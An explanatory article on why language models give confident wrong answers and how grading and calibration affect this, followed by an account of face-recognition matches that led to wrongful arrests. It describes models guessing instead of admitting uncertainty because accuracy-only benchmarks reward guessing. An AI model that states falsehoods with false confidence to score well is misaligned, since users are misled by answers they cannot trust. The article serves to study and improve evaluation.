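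A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly, because documents about people do state birthdays. The result assumes that the pretrained model is calibrated, meaning that it produces each kind of text about as often as that kind occurs in the collection. Such a model can still state falsehoods.

In the second stage, developers try to reduce such errors, but most tests of their progress give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random, with p at 1/365, gives a higher average score than declining to answer.

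The language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked it to answer only if it knew. Comparing repeated answers would have exposed that error, but it would not expose the errors that Simhi and colleagues found, which stay the same from one answer to the next.

The theory that grading models on accuracy encourages confident false answers is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini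 made far fewer errors. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the less reliable model. These findings don't show how much different grading would reduce the problem.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how an answer will be graded, and subtracting points for errors. A right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. If the test's designer wants an answer only when the chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

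p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of t.

| Chance of being right | t = 0.5 (error costs 1) | t = 0.75 (error costs 3) | t = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

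This rule is equivalent to the one for checking parcels. When t is 0.9, declining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 10 points less. So c/H is 0.1, and the model should decline when its chance of error is above 10%.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether such grading would favour more careful models by adding a safeguard to four frontier models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The results with no stated penalty can be derived from the published scores.

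| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers by two-thirds, but judged by accuracy alone, Gemini did worse, falling from 71% to 61%. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raises Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

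When Kalai and colleagues included the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers the model gave were right.

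The rule works only if the model has a good estimate of p. If the model's estimate for a false answer is above 0.9, it will still give that answer, and the safeguard won't catch the error if the model repeats it. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Outside a test, the developer has to guess how much harm an error would do.

### How often current models answer wrongly

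Benchmarks of "confident" errors usually count the wrong answers a model gave when it could have declined, without measuring its confidence. They differ in the total they divide this count by.

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures a model's *hallucination rate*, which is the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Live in the Future lists rates from spring 2026 of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so it gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions (86% of the remaining 43%).

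A model with a higher hallucination rate can make fewer errors, because the rate covers only the questions that the model doesn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and declines 1 has a rate of 90% (9 of 10). Another that gets 50 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 32 has a rate of 36% (18 of 50) but makes twice as many errors. Someone estimating risk also needs to know how common the questions that a model can't answer are.

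Other tests use questions without a right answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented names of bacteria and asked how much is known about each species, explicitly allowing "NA" for unknown ones. Across all models, 34% of the replies treated an invented species as real. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4, but 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave wrong answers to almost half the questions on SimpleQA, so models that decline reliably in one setting can often guess in another. They may have declined more on the bacteria test because they were explicitly allowed to, or because an invented name is easier to recognise as unknown than an obscure fact about a real person.

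For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, choosing the kind that members of the public might ask. Staff assessed answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, for accuracy, openness about uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A few also gave inconsistent answers over time, which collecting ten answers within a minute might not have revealed.

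### Models sold on calibrated confidence

Some companies now sell models that return probabilities instead of text. The best known is Jev, which the start-up TypeSafe released in September 2026. A customer's software sends Jev a situation, a question and a list of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe says it trained Jev so that these probabilities match outcomes. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the launch. In those papers, Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost, but it was less accurate than other models on harder tasks.

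Jev also returns a "confidence", which is 0 when the probabilities are evenly split and 1 when one answer has all the probability, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains. Brom and Weigang give the formula. With k possible answers and a probability m for the top one,

confidence = (k × m − 1)/(k − 1).

A confidence of 0.6 therefore means that the top answer has a probability of 80% if there are two options, 70% if there are four and 64% if there are ten. An operator who uses one confidence threshold for all questions will accept different chances of error without noticing.

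Laya, a similar model that anyone can download, outputs the top answer's probability and a "confidence" score that depends on how the probability is spread over all the answers. With three options, probabilities of 65%, 17.5% and 17.5% give a confidence of 0.19, while 60%, 40% and 0% give 0.39. The second case has the higher confidence although its top answer is less likely to be right.

Brom and Weigang tested whether an operator can guarantee that at least 95% of the answers accepted from such models are right. They used short requests to a voice assistant and set a threshold for accepting answers. When they chose the threshold from the observed error rate alone, it missed the 95% target in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that allows for chance, much like the upper bounds for photographs, met the target in all 190.

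That guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Brom and Weigang set Jev's threshold on English requests and applied it to 51 other languages and regional variants, the guarantee held in 8 of them. Ordinary typing errors also broke guarantees based on clean text. On newly collected requests, even the rules that allow for chance failed in two of six cases.

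Other tests of Jev's calibration gave conflicting results. Brom and Weigang cite one in which Jev was well calibrated on 37 datasets and another in which it was systematically underconfident on artificial policy questions. In a study of Indonesian regional languages, its calibration error didn't grow, but its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. An operator who monitored only calibration error would have missed the change.

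Operators often send low-confidence cases to a stronger model. Tang and Zheng warn that confidence is least informative on deliberately misleading examples, and that the stronger model may repeat the first model's confident errors. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, models from different families mostly failed on different questions, so a second model should catch some errors, though how many depends on the pair of models and the task.

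The clearest evidence that returning probabilities directly can help comes from medicine. Tang and Chen trained two versions of one model on the same images. One wrote its answers as text, and the other returned a probability for each possible answer. The second version's calibration error was up to ten times smaller, and its predictions were about as accurate. It did slightly better at classifying images and worse at counting blood cells. It also received more detailed training labels, so the new format may not explain all of the improvement.

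### Low error rates and harm

Newer models decline to answer more often. OpenAI writes in *Why language models hallucinate* that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models but still does so. GPT-5-nano's 0.5% error rate on invented bacteria is impressive, but it reflects one error in 200 questions, and the 95% upper bound is about 2.4%. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the same model stated nearly the same confidence for every case and was right about as often as if it had always given the more common answer. Its skill at declining invented names is therefore little evidence of whether its stated confidence is useful elsewhere.

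An average also counts every error equally. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a false weight limit for a lift. Acting on the answer about the lift can be riskier even if that answer is far less likely to be wrong, because an error could do more harm.

Errors can also fall on the same people every time. About 84% of the UK's population lives in England, so a chatbot that always gives the English rule on a benefit would be right for most people who ask. All of its errors would affect people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, who might miss a payment they are entitled to.

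## Face-recognition matches that led to wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to identify strangers in photographs, such as frames from a shop's security video. The software compares the face with millions of stored pictures and returns the most similar ones, often with a similarity score for each. An officer can easily misread a "93% match" as a 93% chance of having found the culprit, when the true chance may be below 5%. Innocent people have gone to jail because of such matches, in one case for more than five months.

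### How a face search produces a score

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), written for a wrongly arrested man's lawsuit, explains how a face-recognition search works. The software finds the face in a picture of an unidentified person, the *probe image*, and turns it into a *template*, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares this template with the ones it has already made for every picture in the database and calculates a *similarity score* for each pair. The score is higher the more alike the two templates are.

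Each developer uses its own formula to calculate scores, so scores from different programs can't be compared. The scales also differ. In an affidavit published by NACDL (2019), an association of American defence lawyers, one example score is "Match 96.03%" and another is a whole number with no stated maximum.

A face-recognition score depends only on the two pictures being compared, so even when it is written as a percentage, it is not the probability that they show the same person. That probability also depends on how often pictures of different people score as high, how many faces the police searched, and whether the culprit is in the database.

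An operator can usually set how many candidates the software returns and a threshold that a candidate's score must reach, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory describes in a test of police software (NPL, 2025). Without a threshold, the software always fills its list with the most similar faces it can find, however low their scores, even if the culprit isn't in the database and everyone on the list is therefore innocent.

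### Ten false candidates for every search

Suppose police search 10 million people, with one picture of each. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. At one in a million it sounds negligible, but 10 million comparisons still produce about ten false candidates. Suppose also that the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database, and that the search always finds a culprit who is there. On average, a search then returns half a true match and ten false ones, so the share of matches that are right is

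0.5/(0.5 + 10) = 1/21,

or 4.8%. The table repeats the calculation for databases of other sizes. The largest is about the size of Michigan's, if each picture there counts as a separate person.

| People searched | False candidates expected | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| 1 million | 1 | 33% |
| 10 million | 10 | 4.8% (1 in 21) |
| 49 million | 49 | 1.0% (1 in 99) |

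The software, the threshold and the pair of pictures could be identical in all four rows. As with cleared X-rays, the chance that a result is right depends on the population. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but even if the culprit were certain to be among the 49 million, only 2% of matches would be right. For 95% of matches to be right in a database of 10 million, the false match rate would have to fall to about one in 380 million.

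An officer will probably start with the top-ranked candidate, who is more likely than the others to be the culprit. But the culprit is missing from the database half the time, and the search will almost always return someone anyway, because it produces ten false candidates on average. Over many searches, the top candidate can't be right more than about half the time.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

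In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched about 49 million pictures for the thief with two algorithms, and each returned 243 candidates. An old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams came ninth on one list, and he wasn't on the other. His current licence photo was in the same database but appeared on neither list. A separate search of an FBI system returned no candidates. King argues that the absence of Williams's current photo from the lists and the empty FBI search should both have raised doubts.

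An analyst picked Williams out of the 486 pictures by eye. She rated the image of the thief as poor, and eight of the 13 features on her checklist were at least partly hidden. A supervisor received the two pictures at noon and approved the match four minutes later.

The report that went to Detroit warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for an arrest. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Williams, the report contained no similarity score and the Detroit police never asked for one. The detective told the court that face recognition "came back with a hit". The false confidence in this case came from the word "hit", since the detective had no score to misread.

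The detective tried and failed to arrange a photo lineup with staff who had been in the shop. He then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she chose Williams. The ACLU alleges that Williams was on his way home from work outside Detroit during the theft, and that the detective never checked his whereabouts. It also alleges that police had a number plate linked to the thief through other thefts that had no connection with Williams.

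Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The detective concluded within days that Williams wasn't the man in the video, and the charges were later dropped. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024).

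James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said the technology would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone. His rough estimate is close to the 95% of matches that are wrong in the example with 10 million people.

### The "93% match" in Florida

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. A police sergeant ran the man's picture through face recognition and reported a "93% match on facial features" between the man and Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. This account comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Dillon's lawsuit, so it gives only Dillon's side.

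The picture was apparently an officer's phone photo of a computer screen showing the security video, with the man's face turned away and partly in shadow. The investigating officer received only one name and a percentage, and the ACLU alleges that the sergeant didn't pass on how many candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

The officer had several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager said the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon told the officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Number-plate cameras had recorded neither of his vehicles in the county over the three days around the incident. The ACLU alleges that the officer left all of this out of his arrest warrant application but included the 93% figure.

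The officer also seems to have skipped some simple checks. The suspect had apparently ordered online, which would have left a payment record or a phone number, but the officer never asked McDonald's for either. Nobody showed the girl any photographs, but the manager looked at six and wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's.

Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024 and pledged his truck to pay for his release. According to Good Morning America, prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but it took him nearly a year to clear his record.

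### A search for the wrong face

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she has never visited. Someone had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran a face-recognition search on the photo from a fake ID and told Fargo police about a possible match to Lipps. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the bank's security pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

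Even a perfect match would have shown only whose photograph was on the fake ID, and a fraudster can use anyone's photograph. The police needed to know who had used the ID. The doctors using the pneumonia model also needed to know something other than what it predicted.

West Fargo's software had labelled Lipps only a "potential suspect with similar features", and the city's detectives didn't think they had enough evidence to charge anyone. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) recounts that a Fargo detective compared the security video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving-licence photo, and Lipps became a suspect. Her lawyers say that Fargo's police didn't make basic inquiries before seeking a warrant.

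The police chief admitted errors in March 2026 and apologised for the loss of public trust, but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Lipps sued for $10 million in September, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

### Why a lineup repeats the mistake

In both Detroit and Jacksonville Beach, a witness picked the man the software had found, and the police treated this as a second piece of evidence. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. In more than half of them, a witness chose the wrong person from a set of photographs.

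Face-recognition software selects suspects because they look like the culprit. The police then fill the photo lineup with other people who look like the suspect, so the suspect is likely to be the closest match to the culprit in the lineup. Even a witness with a good memory may therefore pick an innocent lookalike.

A witness's choice can prove very little. Suppose a match has a 1 in 21 chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 20, and the witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time.

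- If the witness would pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16. They rise to 16:20, a probability of 44%.
- If the suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 80/60. They rise to about 1:15, a probability of 6%.

The contractor in Detroit added even less evidence, because she compared Williams with the same video the police already had. A phone record or card payment that places a suspect at the scene is much better evidence, since looking like the culprit doesn't make an innocent person more likely to have been there.

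Expert review may not solve the problem either. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated searches.

### Accuracy in tests and with poor pictures

King reported in 2023 that the best algorithms were up to 99.99% accurate under ideal conditions when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them on a database of 12 million mugshots. That doesn't mean 99.99% of matches in police work are right.

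A face-recognition search can fail in two ways. According to NPL, accurate software should return the right person, preferably first, if that person is in the database, and nobody above the threshold otherwise. Software that does the first well may still fail at the second. NIST points out that a system set to return a fixed number of candidates will produce false ones in every search for someone who isn't in the database.

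Picture quality also matters, and a common measure of it is the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. In one NIST report that King cites, the average was 113 for mugshots and 38 for webcam pictures. King estimates that the picture of the Detroit thief had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes, and knows of no large test on images that small. Software has to enlarge such a face by guessing the missing pixels. The scores of true matches then fall towards the highest scores of false ones, so no threshold can separate the two well.

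Error rates also differ between groups of people. In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. King and colleagues found that pairs of African American faces got higher scores than pairs of white faces, whether or not the two pictures showed the same person, so more false matches passed any given threshold. In the example with 10 million people, a false match rate ten times higher for everyone would produce 100 false candidates, and only one match in 201 would be right.

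The best face-recognition software has improved, and the most accurate algorithms show very small differences between demographic groups in recent NIST tests, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The article adds that most algorithms are still more likely to misidentify women, the elderly and people with darker skin.

### The case for using a match as a lead

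A match with a 1 in 21 chance of being right is still very useful. Before the search, each of the 10 million people had a 1 in 20 million chance of being the culprit, so the match makes that chance almost a million times higher. Two such searches would produce about 21 candidates, including one culprit on average. The probability is the same whether police investigate or arrest these people, but a mistaken arrest does far more harm. Checking where all 21 were at the time of the crime takes some police work, whereas arresting them all would put about 20 innocent people in jail.

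King, whose report is highly critical of the Detroit police, calls the technology a "very powerful tool" because it can search tens of millions of pictures in seconds or minutes. It may also reduce serious crime. Two researchers affiliated with Georgia State University wrote that homicide rates fell significantly in places where police use it, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*. That doesn't show that face recognition caused the drop, since those places may have changed their policing in other ways.

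Calling a match a lead didn't protect the people who were arrested. The report on Williams warned that the match was only a lead, and Jacksonville Beach already had a written policy that results are "strictly investigative leads". The ACLU complains that the policy didn't specify what an officer must check before asking for a warrant.

Under the June 2024 settlement, Detroit's police now need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to a crime before they make an arrest, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU of Michigan says they also can't hold a lineup based only on a face-recognition lead, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years. The settlement also requires training and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Searches have become rare, and in one year Detroit's police ran nine,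 one of which produced a lead.

Rules vary widely elsewhere in the United States. The ACLU lists at least 20 jurisdictions that ban police use of face recognition, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont. Indiana, like Detroit, forbids arrests based only on a match and a lineup. Fargo's police chief temporarily banned the use of face recognition from other police departments, which had made Lipps a suspect.

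In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective for wrongful arrest. The detective had allegedly relied on face recognition alone to identify him as a cheque fraudster. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), but did not decide whether the detective is liable.

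King also recommends rejecting poor-quality pictures before the search, which most commercial systems can do automatically. This would probably have stopped the search that led to Williams, but it wouldn't have helped Lipps, whose case depended on a misunderstanding about which picture the police had searched with.

### How people respond to confidence and accuracy figures

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output *automation bias*. A precise figure such as 93% may make this worse, but the arrests alone don't establish how much the number mattered, since Williams's case involved no such figure.

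Experiments offer better evidence about how a machine's advice changes people's judgement. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in which researchers at three French and Italian universities compared people who had access to an AI's advice with people who didn't.

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know" | 44% | 3% |
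| Accuracy | 27% | 9% |
| Confidence | 30% | 76% |

People's confidence was close to their accuracy without the advice, but exceeded it by 67 percentage points when they received the advice. If the accuracy figures cover all the questions, the share of wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%, mainly because people no longer declined to answer. Offering them money barely helped.

People did so badly because they trusted wrong answers from the AI, so the experiment is a poor guide to the effect of advice that is usually right. It is more relevant to face searches, where most candidates can be innocent even if the software works as intended. It also suggests that a person who reviews a machine's answer may not provide an independent check, because the answer can make them less willing to admit they don't know.

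*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but describing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The participants who made better decisions didn't report a better understanding of the system.

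This result makes sense because overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Wang and colleagues use the study to make recommendations for doctors, not police, but a similar approach could work for face searches. Alongside the score or instead of it, an officer could see how often matches from equally dark and blurred pictures were right. Detroit's audit could provide some of these figures, but only for matches that led to a warrant, so it would leave out false matches that detectives had already ruled out.
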